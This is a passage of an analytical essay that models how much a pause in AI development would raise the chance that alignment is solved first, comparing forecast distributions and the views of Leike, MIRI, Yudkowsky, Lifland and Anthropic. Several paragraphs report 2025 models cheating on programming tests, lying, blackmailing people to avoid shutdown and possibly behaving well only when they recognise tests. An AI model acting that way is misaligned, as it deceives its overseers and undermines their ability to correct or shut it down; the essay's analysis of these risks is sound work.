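| Log-uniform, up to 1,000 years | 1.0% | 1.0 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| Log-uniform, up to 1,000,000 years | 0.4% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The Pareto forecast gives almost the same value for one year as the curve that a few people in London drew, though it uses no information except how long the work has gone on. The match is mostly luck. The Pareto median is 2053, sixteen years later than theirs, but more of its probability falls on the next few years. A bell curve centred on 2053 with a ten-year spread would give the year a value of only 0.2 points. MIRI's *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports a similar conclusion from Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, whose work Cotton-Barratt credits for the Pareto model. They were forecasting when people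 will have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI needs, not when AGI will arrive. They concluded that people using a Pareto forecast should put much more emphasis on short-term strategies than people using a bell curve with the same median.

The forecasts differ more over longer delays. If the forecast is a bell curve with alignment expected some years after dangerous AI, each year of delay is at first worth more than the one before. Under the Pareto and log-uniform forecasts, the first year is worth the most and the value falls with each year after, so someone who holds either forecast can't dismiss a one-year pause by arguing that only a long one would achieve anything.

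A long pause may still be necessary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that governments should prepare for one because the difficulty of alignment is uncertain. At today's level of research, reaching even odds of success would take a pause from 2028 to 2053 with the Pareto forecast, or until about 2162 with the log-uniform forecast up to 1,000 years. No government could credibly promise the longer pause, so the case for pausing on that forecast depends on either raising the chance of success by a few percentage points or greatly increasing research effort.

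### Best guesses treated as certain

Reasoning from a best guess instead of the full distribution can overstate or understate the value of a year's delay. Suppose that danger arrives after exactly 27 years of work. Someone certain that alignment takes 27 and a half years would value the delay at 100 points, and someone certain that it takes 60 would value it at zero. On the log-uniform forecast up to 1,000 years, the delay is worth one point.

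The first person makes the mistake behind many appeals for one last push, which is to assume that the problem is just out of reach and that the extra effort will solve it. If the difficulty could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, it probably doesn't lie in the narrow range that the extra effort covers. But a point estimate can also make work look less valuable than it is. The second person ignores the chance that alignment is easier than it looks, and so sees no reason to try.

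The second error is easy to make with published estimates. *How hard a problem is alignment* guesses that the work is 10–20% done. If researchers have spent about 10,000 person-years, the total would be 50,000 to 100,000, which nobody expects the field to reach by 2028. Taken literally, the guess would make a one-year delay worthless. But its error bars are wide, and nearly all the value of a short delay comes from the possibility that the total is at the low end.

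Cotton-Barratt's original purpose was different, which affects how far these results carry over. In another essay in the series, he points out that extra research usually brings a solution sooner rather than determining whether anyone ever finds it. Extra work on fusion, for example, lets people enjoy the benefits a little sooner. Deciphering a single urgent message is the exception, since the solution may be useful only once. Alignment resembles the message if dangerous AI sets a deadline, so the probability of finishing within a particular year matters a lot.

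### An uncertain capability date

Under a log-uniform alignment forecast, uncertainty about when dangerous AI will arrive makes delay more valuable. Suppose again that the forecast at the start of the work is that alignment will take 1 to 1,000 years, and that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive after 2 years or after 20. A year's delay is worth 5.9 points in the first case and 0.7 in the second, for an average of 3.3. If dangerous AI were certain to arrive after 11 years, the average of the two dates, a year's delay would be worth only 1.3 points.

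The difference arises because 1/t falls steeply at first and then flattens. Moving the date from 11 years to 2 raises the value of a year's delay much more than moving it from 11 to 20 lowers it. With the uncertain date, a year's delay is worth as much as it would be with a certain date just under four years away. The early end of a wide capability forecast therefore matters most in deciding whether a delay is worthwhile.

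But uncertainty lowers the chance of success. Alignment has a 35% chance of coming first if danger is certain to arrive after 11 years, but only a 27% chance if danger could arrive after either 2 or 20 years. The extra time in the later case doesn't make up for the time lost in the earlier one.

### How much depends on the tails

A forecaster who is fairly sure that alignment will be decades late needs to decide how quickly the probability of a surprise falls. Take a gap centred on −30 years with a scale of 5. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the density at zero is about one in a billion per year, and the whole first year of delay is worth about two in a billion. A Cauchy distribution also looks like a bell, but its tails fall only with the square of the distance from the centre. Its density at zero is

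1 / (π × 5 × (1 + 6²)) = 0.0017,

or 0.17 percentage points per year. The two curves have the same centre and the same scale, yet the value of a short delay differs by a factor of about a million.

The Cauchy curve gives alignment a 5% chance of coming first without any delay, and someone who finds that absurd shouldn't use it. But the bell curve assumes that forecasters make a thirty-year error only about once in a billion forecasts. The Metaculus median for AGI moved by eight or nine years between 2022 and 2026, and nobody has a better record on alignment. A heavier tail seems much easier to defend, even if the Cauchy goes too far.

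Heavy tails raise the value of delay only when the expected gap is large compared with the scale. If the gap is centred on zero with the same scale, a short delay is worth 8.0 points per year under the bell curve but 6.4 under the Cauchy, because the Cauchy has less probability near the centre and more at the extremes. Even when heavy tails do raise the value, 0.17 points is a small benefit compared with the three or so in the 2028 example.

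Some heavy-tailed distributions, including the Cauchy and the Pareto with α = 1, have no finite average. Ord warns that any conclusion from such an average depends on extreme values far beyond the data, and that some unknown factor may cut those values off. This problem largely doesn't affect the value of a year's delay, which is a probability within a single year and so depends little on whether a very late solution would take three hundred years or three million.

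### If alignment never arrives

All these forecasts assume that a solution exists. A reader commenting on the forum version of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt's first essay, raised the possibility that a problem is impossible. The correction offered in reply was to multiply the value of working on the problem by p, the probability that it is possible. The same correction applies to the value of delay, because an extra year can't help if alignment is impossible.

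The probability p has to reflect the failures so far. Suppose that before the work began there was a 20% chance that alignment was impossible, and that otherwise it would take between 1 and 1,000 years. Twenty-six years without a solution would rule out 47% of the possible cases but none of the impossible ones. The chance that alignment never arrives would rise to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.53) = 32%.

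A year's delay in 2028 would then be worth 0.7 points instead of 1.0, and no delay could raise the chance of success above 68%. Failure therefore raises the value of the next year by ruling out easy cases, but also lowers it by making it more likely that the problem is impossible.

The million-year forecast is already close to a forecast that the problem will never be solved. After 26 years without a solution, 65% of its probability lies beyond year 1,000. Whether that 65% represents a very hard problem or an impossible one hardly changes the value of any delay that people might arrange.

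*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the case for a high chance that alignment is never solved. Verification is limited because no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property, and even for simpler neural networks, checking can take too much computation to be practical. Monitoring has similar limits, since for sufficiently expressive systems no procedure can always determine whether an action will cause harm. Training doesn't avoid the difficulty, because it optimises an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and optimising it harder can make the real result worse.

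Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that people can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. The results rule out a universal guarantee, but reaching the alignment date requires only a method good enough to make dangerously capable AI safe. Engineers cannot verify arbitrary programs either, yet they build reliable software by writing programs they can check. The theorems should greatly raise the chance of "never" for someone who demands proof across every possible situation, but raise it much less for someone who would accept a low risk from a system designed to be checkable.

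Another of Großmann's arguments is harder to fit into the model. Human values differ and change, and AI may change them too, so a system that meets today's target could fail a later one. Individually aligned systems could also cause harm together. Safety work would then have no completion date, and a delay would help by giving institutions time to adapt. A calculation with a single alignment date leaves out that benefit.

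A problem that nobody knows how to start on is also different from one that can never be solved. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) uses teleportation as an example. Even if the laws of physics allow it, nobody has a plan for achieving it, so another researcher would be unlikely to help. Someone who thinks alignment is in that position should place almost no value on a short delay, while still allowing that a long one might lead to a plan.

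### Objections to the log-uniform prior

The limits of the box look arbitrary. The lower limit drops out of the formula once researchers have passed it without success. The upper limit remains, but the answer depends only on its logarithm. Cotton-Barratt argues that for a problem that might be easy and might be extremely hard, this term can rarely change the answer by more than about a factor of ten. An error of that size matters little when choosing between causes that differ ten-thousandfold in scale, but even a smaller one could matter here. In the 2028 example, the thousand-year and million-year forecasts give answers that differ by a factor of three, and a government might well accept a pause for one point but not for a third of a point.

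People also usually know something about a problem's difficulty. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior" and gives the Covid vaccine as a case where people knew more. Doubling a $1 million budget was never going to supply billions of people, but doubling a $100 billion budget might. Cotton-Barratt gives two similar exceptions. If part of the task has a known minimum length, success before then is impossible, and the probability of success may cluster just after it. If a slow but reliable method exists, the probability spikes at the date that method would finish.

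Both exceptions could apply to alignment. A new method would need testing before anyone relied on it, so if the capability date is a year away and there is no candidate method yet, the Pareto value of 3.4 points is probably too high. *How hard a problem is alignment* predicts that the work will resemble nuclear or air safety, where engineers add precautions one at a time until the system is safe enough. That suggests slow, fairly predictable progress and a narrower forecast than the log-uniform one. But *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that methods developed on weaker systems may fail on much more capable ones, with no chance to correct them. If so, steady progress on today's models is weaker evidence of how much work remains than it appears to be.

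Another reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay asked whether any set of solved problems had ever followed a Pareto distribution. Cotton-Barratt replied that he wasn't really defending that distribution and referred the reader to Fallenstein and Mennen. Some evidence now comes from *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, which reports that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year, while the number of mathematicians grows roughly exponentially. Together, these imply a Pareto distribution in total effort. If the chance that a conjecture remains unproved falls as e^(−λt) and total effort grows as e^(gt), that chance falls as effort to the power −λ/g. This supports the general shape for mathematics, but conjectures are problems that experts thought worth stating, and alignment is much less well defined.

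Successful predictions of other lifespans are weaker evidence. The astrophysicist Richard Gott predicted how long 313 world leaders would stay in power, using only how long they had already served, and 94% of them left within the 95% range. But Ord shows that predictions like this, when made at a random moment, are well calibrated for any distribution of lifespans, including that of humans, which isn't a Pareto distribution. People are asking about alignment because dangerous AI seems close, so they aren't asking at a random moment.

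The most damaging objection to the numbers above is that they assume constant research effort. Cotton-Barratt's models measure difficulty in resources, and we used that assumption to convert resources to years. If effort grows exponentially, total effort doubles at regular intervals, so a log-uniform forecast over effort becomes a uniform forecast over calendar years. Suppose that researchers have spent 10,000 person-years on alignment and that it needs at most 3.5 million, the number that led to Apollo. If the total grows by 25% a year, it reaches that limit in 26 years, and each of those years has a 3.8% chance of being the one in which alignment is solved. With 10% growth it takes 61 years, and the annual chance is 1.6%.

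If the field instead kept adding 2,000 person-years every year, the next year of delay would be worth 3.1 points and the tenth only 1.2. This decline comes from assuming constant effort. If effort grows exponentially, a year's delay is worth the same whether danger comes in 2, 11 or 20 years, and uncertainty about the capability date no longer raises that value. The long tail also disappears. Ord finds that a Pareto tail survives if the yearly chance of success grows as a power of time, but not if it grows exponentially.

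The choice of unit made a large difference when Davidson used a similar method to forecast AGI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In the central case, counting past attempts in calendar years gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, counting them in researcher-years gave 8%, and counting them in computing power gave 15%. All three look much too low compared with forecasts made in 2026, though computing power, the fastest-growing unit, came closest.

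Alignment research could speed up in the same way if AI does much of the work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers the objection that a short pause would therefore be enough, and replies that AI companies have not published detailed plans for automating the research. But more effort may not help equally with every kind of difficulty. *How hard a problem is alignment* estimates that mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P vs NP, far less than Apollo took, yet Olah's chart ranks it as harder. Few people can work on it, and progress may depend on an idea that funding can't reliably produce. If alignment needs an idea of that kind, person-years are a poor guide to when it will arrive, and a pause that only adds person-years could achieve much less than 3.8 points a year.

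## When alignment is almost sure to be early, or far too late

Some people are more certain about how hard alignment is. Some researchers think their existing methods will probably be enough, while others expect to need decades, which nobody plans to give them. People confident of either view have little reason to want a single extra year, although those who expect to need decades have a very good reason to want a delay of twenty years.

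### Researchers who expect present methods to be enough

The optimism rests mostly on how language models behaved in 2025. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, describes a worrying start to that year. Companies were relying much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Some theories of misalignment predict that this will produce deceptive agents, and the early results seemed to support them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models would blackmail people to avoid a shutdown. Leike wrote an internal memo about the danger, but by the end of the year the memo looked too gloomy.

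Anthropic now measures alignment mainly by automated auditing. One AI uses a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, to try to provoke the model under test into behaving badly, and another grades the result. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May. Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched it. A little extra training data and some new training scenarios were enough to reduce blackmail and similar behaviour to roughly zero, where it stayed.

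Models might behave well only when they recognise a test. Anthropic found a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests and removed it. The model then recognised tests less often and misbehaved less, so Leike's best guess is that test recognition explains only a small part of the improvement.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso goes further in *Alignment will happen by default*, which argues that getting models to do what people intend is "basically happening". Part of the evidence is an experiment in which a model had an opportunity for insider trading. The model almost never made the trade when its instructions strongly discouraged it, and almost always did when they strongly encouraged it. *Alignment will happen by default* concludes that the model was trying to work out what its operators wanted and complied once they made it clear. The experiment is good evidence about whether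 models follow intentions people can state in advance, but weaker evidence about a system whose operators don't understand its actions well enough to forbid the bad ones.

Hardly anyone holds the optimistic view without reservations. Garriga-Alonso is "not fully convinced" of it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but still considers alignment unsolved. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models have been better aligned, but finds the improvement too slow for the rising stakes. Leike describes today's work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once people can't, many current techniques won't work the same way, and nobody has solved alignment for that stage.

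Leike hopes that people won't have to solve the harder problem themselves. They would only need to build a trustworthy AI that does alignment research as well as they do, and it could work on that problem. Claude was already writing almost all of the team's research code. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This suggests that the tools were raising output per person by roughly 11–33%, which is useful but far from enough to replace the researchers.

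### Fifteen years to spare

Suppose that someone expects alignment to arrive fifteen years before dangerous AI, and that the gap has a spread of five years. On a bell curve, alignment is late only if the forecast misses by more than three standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.13%. Write Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. A year's delay is worth

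P(−1 < D ≤ 0) = Φ(−3) − Φ(−3.2) = 0.07 percentage points.

That is a chance of about one in 1,500 that the year decides the outcome. Bringing dangerous AI forward by a year would cost

P(0 < D ≤ 1) = Φ(−2.8) − Φ(−3) = 0.12 percentage points.

Acceleration loses more points than delay gains because it removes years nearer the centre of the curve. The loss also grows quickly, from 2.1 points for five years of acceleration to 16 for ten, so a person with this forecast can be relaxed about a single year of acceleration but not about a decade.

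The example suits someone with long AI timelines, because if dangerous AI arrives in 2028, a fifteen-year lead would mean that researchers had finished alignment in 2013. An optimist with short timelines has to believe instead that a good enough method already exists or very nearly does. If one already exists, a delay doesn't improve the chance of having alignment in time. For someone who is 95% sure that one exists, a delay of any length can raise that chance by at most five percentage points, and the value of the first year depends only on what they think happens in the other 5% of cases.

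Leike's argument doesn't imply a long lead either. The same advances would produce both the AI that could do alignment research and the AI that makes alignment urgent, and Leike warns that automated research may speed up capabilities so much that little time remains. An optimist of this kind might expect the two dates to fall within a year or two of each other. With an average gap of zero and a spread of two years, a year's delay is worth 19 points, if alignment researchers can keep using their AI systems during it. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy can therefore still have good reason to want a delay very much, unless they also expect alignment to arrive comfortably early.

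### What risk is left

In the fifteen-year example, the chance that alignment comes too late is only 0.13%, so other dangers matter far more. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, has found that basic methods of using weaker AI to supervise stronger AI work better than expected. The researcher David Dalrymple thinks current models are more aligned than he expected. Even so, the lower end of his range for existential risk from AI is 5%, nearly forty times the chance in the example.

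How much of that 5% a year's delay could remove depends on its causes. If all of it came from alignment arriving late, with the same five-year spread, the expected lead would be only about eight years and the delay would be worth 1.7 points. If it came from other causes, the delay might be worth nothing. Leike notes that it would be easy to train a malicious version of Claude that was just as capable, so a working method doesn't guarantee that everyone will use it well. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that misuse, mass unemployment and concentrated power would remain problems even if researchers solved alignment quickly, and that world leaders would probably want years to deal with them.

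A method could also be wrong without anyone noticing. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* argued that human science is reliable largely because separate groups make different mistakes and catch each other's. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most alignment research, their mistakes would tend to coincide. The research would be hard to check because it involves small judgements throughout, including which results to plot and which patterns to flag. The reader added that people would also become less able to train good judgement into models as the models pass human ability. If researchers wrongly believed they had finished, they would probably spend an extra year much as they had spent the one before. The delay would help only if someone used it to look for the error independently.

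### The case that alignment needs decades

MIRI draws the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. In its proposal for an international agreement, it points out that users can still trick leading models into producing forbidden output, and that the models cheat on tasks and lie despite their developers' efforts to stop them. Leike's team treats such behaviour as a problem that yielded to simple fixes, while MIRI sees it as a sign that developers are failing at a far easier version of the problem they will eventually face.

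The technical reason for pessimism is that developers don't write an AI's goals. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more until the behaviour looks right, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to confirm what the system is pursuing or to set a goal by hand. MIRI also expects the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure. It doubts that automated researchers will solve alignment in time, because the first ones may be too weak to do it quickly and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Either kind would already have to be aligned, or at least controlled firmly enough to do useful work.

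Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the lack of second chances matters even more than the lack of time. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the book's website, they say that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough to align artificial superintelligence (ASI). But without the chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter, they think even three hundred years would very likely end in the wrong answer. They compare this to astronomy, where scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun went round the Earth, and gave up the idea only after Galileo's telescope showed moons going round Jupiter. With superintelligence, people who held a mistaken theory would die in the same event that proved it wrong.

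Optimists reply that developers get plenty of retries. When a chatbot misbehaves, its makers are embarrassed and learn from it. They also argue that no single model will suddenly overpower everyone, because better models are expensive and improve gradually. The record of 2025 supports them for failures that people can see and survive. The dispute is over whether lessons from those failures will carry over to systems whose work people can't follow, and Leike concedes in his remark about easy mode that this is still open.

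### The halt that pessimists ask for

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called this "an improvement on the margin" but refused to sign, saying that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. The essay argued that people who had just grasped the risk shouldn't be told that six months would fix it. Yudkowsky called instead for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large new training runs.

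AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its 2023 abilities. In a passage of the essay quoted on Glenn Beck's website, Yudkowsky also wrote that making superhuman AI safe, merely in the sense that it doesn't kill everyone, "could very reasonably take at least half that long". On that estimate, counting from 2023, the work would finish in the 2050s at the earliest.

MIRI's proposal likewise sets no end date for its halt and mentions "potentially decades". The conditions for lifting the halt might include agreement that the alignment methods work and a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years, a record that a one-year pause is too short to produce.

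An indefinite halt need not be permanent. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that monitoring would eventually fail, because researchers would find much cheaper ways to build AI or a rogue group would get round the ban. They note that biotechnology is advancing too, and hope that it could eventually produce people clever enough to solve the alignment problem.

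### Why the first year is worth the least

Now suppose someone expects alignment to arrive fifteen years after dangerous AI, again with a spread of five years. Without a delay, alignment has a 0.13% chance of coming first. The table shows how much halts of different lengths would add to that chance, and how much of each increase comes from the halt's last year.

| Length of halt | Total value (points) | Value of the last year (points) |
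|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5 years | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 years | 16 | 4.4 |
| 15 years | 50 | 7.9 |
| 20 years | 84 | 5.3 |
| 30 years | 99.7 | 0.12 |

As in the earlier example with alignment five years late, the value of each successive year rises as the capability date moves nearer the middle of the alignment forecast. If alignment is on average L years late and the gap has a spread of s, year n + 1 is worth about

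exp((L − n)/s²)

times as much as year n. Here, the second year is worth 1.75 times as much as the first and the eleventh 1.2 times as much as the tenth. The values stop rising after fifteen years, because by then the halt has made up the expected lateness.

A twenty-year halt is worth 700 times as much as a one-year halt, though it is only twenty times as long. Yudkowsky's response to the open letter fits this result well. On these numbers, a six-month pause adds 0.05 points, which is only a marginal improvement.

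The easiest halts to arrange fall in the part of the table where each year of delay adds least. MIRI estimated in late 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the closest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years, which would be worth 0.3 points. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, is a scenario in which a verified deal between the two countries holds superintelligence back until 2040 and gives researchers a decade of cautious work to solve alignment. If the capability date would otherwise have been 2028, the deal would delay it by twelve years, which would be worth 27 points.

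A twenty-year halt would also have to restrict some AI research, while a one-year halt could probably restrict only training. According to MIRI, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train an AI of a given ability by about a factor of three each year. Its proposed agreement would ban unmonitored clusters with more computing power than sixteen H100s, a widely used AI chip. If research on algorithms continued, that limit would have to fall below a single chip within three years to give the same protection. MIRI therefore wants to restrict some AI research as well as training.

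These results depend on a forecast with a peak. With the log-uniform and Pareto forecasts and constant research effort, the first year was worth the most. The curve also departs from Yudkowsky and Soares's view by making success almost certain after thirty years. If three hundred years without retries gave only a 10% chance of the right answer, spread evenly over the period, a year would be worth 0.03 percentage points and a twenty-year halt 0.7. On that view, a long halt is worth having mainly because it gives other things time to change, such as who does the research.

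MIRI's proposal is less extreme. It says a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Such a pause is worth only two points if the spread is five years, which few people would call substantial, but nine points if the spread is ten, so MIRI's statement seems to fit the wider forecast better.

### When safety work lowers the risk gradually

Bostrom's model gives different results because it has no alignment date. It starts with some probability of catastrophe, and safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk each year. If that fraction is 10%, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Bostrom then calculates how long to wait before launching superintelligence to maximize the life expectancy of people now alive. The last column of this table adds the percentage-point drop in a 50% risk from the first year of waiting.

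| Fraction of risk removed each year | Best wait, 50% initial risk | Best wait, 99% initial risk | Gain from first year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | 0 |
| 1% | Launch at once | 35.5 years | 0.5 |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 15.9 years | 5 |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 4.9 years | 25 |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 45 |

If work on alignment cuts the remaining risk by a moderate 10% a year, waits of around a decade or more are best when the initial risk is 50% or higher. At 90% a year, two years or less is enough. If progress is very slow, the best wait depends on the initial risk. With a 50% risk, a year's work at 1% removes only half a percentage point, while about one person in forty dies during the year from ordinary causes. With a 99% risk, launching would almost certainly kill everyone, so people lose little by postponing it, and the best wait is 35.5 years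 at 1% a year and 58.1 years at 0.1%.

The waits account for deaths during the delay, but the last column doesn't. That column shows that a year can be worth a great deal even when the best wait is short. If safety work halves the risk each year, the first year is worth 25 points.

In Bostrom's model, the first year of delay always removes the most risk, because each later year removes the same fraction of a smaller amount. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% of its current value each year, a one-year delay lowers it by 1.0 points, ten years by 9.5 and twenty years by 18. The bell curve with alignment fifteen years late started from almost the same risk, but the same delays lowered it by 0.12, 16 and 84 points. The results differ because partial progress on alignment reduces the risk in Bostrom's model, whereas in the two-date model research that is only 90% complete when capability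 arrives gives no protection.

Whether pessimists can dismiss a short pause therefore depends on how much partial progress on alignment would help. If better monitoring or more honest models would reduce the danger somewhat, even without a full solution, the first year of delay has modest value. If a superintelligence would exploit any remaining flaw, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, partial progress has almost no value, and only a pause long enough to finish solving alignment will help.

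### A short pause as the start of a long one

The figure of 0.12 points assumes that the pause ends after a year and changes nothing else, but a first year may make further years possible. If a one-year pause raised the probability of a twenty-year halt by one percentage point, that would add 0.01 × 84, or 0.84 points, seven times what the year is worth by itself. For someone who expects alignment to be very late, the pause's effect on later politics matters far more than the research done during the year.

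There are two reasons to expect the effect to be positive. First, temporary measures sometimes last. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 was supposed to run three months but became part of a policy of closing every nuclear plant. Second, a pause might keep a longer halt feasible. MIRI warns that chips will spread and governments may build secret facilities while the world waits to act. Once someone has trained an AI that can cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, governments would have to control how people run such systems as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive. If the pause begins before that point, inspectors can use the year to find the chips and learn to monitor them.

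The effect could just as easily be negative. If the year lowers the probability of a twenty-year halt by one point, the pause has a net value of −0.72 points. On the late forecast, alignment has only about a 0.3% chance of being ready when a one-year pause ends. If it isn't ready, politicians who had promised that a year would be enough would have to explain why they wanted nineteen more. Others might decide that pauses don't work, even though this one had almost no chance of succeeding.

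A pause meant to solve alignment will therefore almost certainly look like a failure after its first year, but one meant to set up inspections can succeed in that time. MIRI's staged plan starts with transparency and confidence-building measures between countries and works up to a full halt, which MIRI says is closer to how arms control has developed. Yudkowsky's refusal to sign the open letter also makes more sense given how much public expectations matter. A six-month pause would have done a little good, but telling the public that six months was the remedy could have made it harder to persuade them that a pause must last decades.

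### How sure anyone can be

A forecaster with a spread of five years is very confident about the order of the dates. In both examples, they think there is only about one chance in 740 that the order will be the reverse of what they expect. The next table keeps the average gap at fifteen years, with either alignment or capability first, and widens the spread.

| Spread | Alignment expected early: 1 year | Alignment expected late: 1 year | Late: 10 years | Late: 20 years |
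|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.07 | 0.12 | 16 | 84 |
| 10 years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 24 | 62 |
| 15 years | 1.6 | 1.7 | 21 | 47 |

Widening the spread from five years to ten makes one year about eighteen times as valuable to the optimist and about twelve times as valuable to the pessimist. Their answers also become nearly the same, even though their best guesses are thirty years apart. The twenty-year halt loses value at the same time, because some of the probability moves to cases where alignment is early anyway or later than even that halt would allow. A pessimist who admits to more uncertainty should therefore care more about short pauses and somewhat less about long ones. (A heavy-tailed forecast would raise the value of the first year even with a narrow centre, but merely splitting one's belief between the two confident extremes would not.)

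The recent record doesn't support the narrower forecasts. In about a year, Leike went from writing a worried memo to being more optimistic than ever, on evidence from a few generations of models. If a year of results can change the views of someone so close to the work that much, another year could presumably change them back. Leike and MIRI published opposite assessments within about two months of each other, and both had seen models cheat and deceive. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* expresses little sympathy for anyone highly confident that an AI takeover would or wouldn't happen.

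*Different senses of alignment by default* arranges opinions on a scale from "alignment is guaranteed" to "alignment is nearly impossible", and suggests concentrating on "affectable worlds", where people's choices make the most difference. Choices about timing matter little at the optimistic end, because things go well regardless, and small efforts fail at the pessimistic end. But both optimists and pessimists can keep their best guess and still think there is a real chance that one year would be enough. If a pessimist who expects alignment to be fifteen years late accepts that this estimate could easily be wrong by fifteen years, the value of the first year of delay rises from 0.12 points to 1.7.

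## Forecasts split between easy, contested and hopeless cases

Someone who can't decide between the optimists and the pessimists might see a fair chance that present methods are enough and a fair chance that alignment is out of reach, and otherwise expect alignment and capability to arrive at close to the same time. This forecast has several separate peaks, and the value of a year's delay depends almost entirely on the one where the two dates are close.

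### Lifland's forecast

Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast of this kind in September 2022. Lifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, asked readers how the risk of existential catastrophe from AI varied with the arrival date of AGI. Lifland's own answer put the overall risk at about 50% and divided the other half into three kinds of success:

- 10%: Alignment turns out not to be that hard, and common-sense safety efforts are enough.
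- 20%: Researchers solve it mainly through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AIs in aligning stronger ones.
- 20%: Hard technical work succeeds with very strong help from governance and coordination. These slow development down and give researchers a long time with systems that are useful to study but not yet able to cause a catastrophe.

Lifland thought that timing would hardly matter in the easy case. It would probably matter most in the contested case, where more time would allow more technical work and let the field grow. Even there the size of the effect was unclear, because researchers might have less time to use strong systems if AGI arrived later. In the hopeless case, Lifland wasn't sure that a later arrival would help at all. It would probably bring more warning shots, but the leading developers by then might care less about alignment and be harder to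 coordinate. Overall, Lifland estimated the risk at 65% if AGI arrived before 2025 and 45% if it arrived after 2060.

The thread drew few replies, and none offered a rival breakdown. One reader recommended an app for estimating the chance of extinction, and another asked which definition of AGI the poll used. Daniel Kokotajlo accidentally voted twice because he didn't realise that two forums shared one poll, and a month later he reported that the question was now on Metaculus. A reader also asked whether misaligned AGI would always end in catastrophe. Lifland replied that people very likely have to solve alignment at some point, but that the first misaligned AGI might not be enough to cause a catastrophe. The capability date could therefore be somewhat later than the arrival of AGI.

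Lifland's later statements are less precise. A 2025 copy of Wikipedia's list of such estimates, hosted by PrivacyTools, gives Lifland's probability of catastrophe as about 35–40%, with no breakdown. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland described being "generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well". According to the same interview, the slowdown in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* lasts only a few months because the writers tried to create an ending that would still go well if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment, but couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. That is evidence about how hard a long delay is to arrange, but only weak evidence about how long alignment will take.

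According to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, Lifland has since helped write *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a much longer delay. The scenario is built on a deal between the United States and China. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, so it doesn't show how likely Lifland now thinks the third kind of success is.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) similarly divides scenarios by how difficult alignment is. In the optimistic scenarios, techniques that already existed in 2023 are largely sufficient. These included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI does much of the rating by following written principles. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering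 effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenarios, alignment is essentially unsolvable, and people must not build very advanced AI.

Anthropic mentions a "near-pessimistic" scenario between the last two, in which the right response could be to halt AI progress while everyone works on safety. This resembles the earlier case where alignment arrives fifteen years late, not the unsolvable case, where no amount of research time helps.

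Anthropic did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. When a reader asked for them, one of its researchers declined to give an official distribution but said staff opinions averaged out to roughly uniform, since no real evidence yet favoured one scenario over another.

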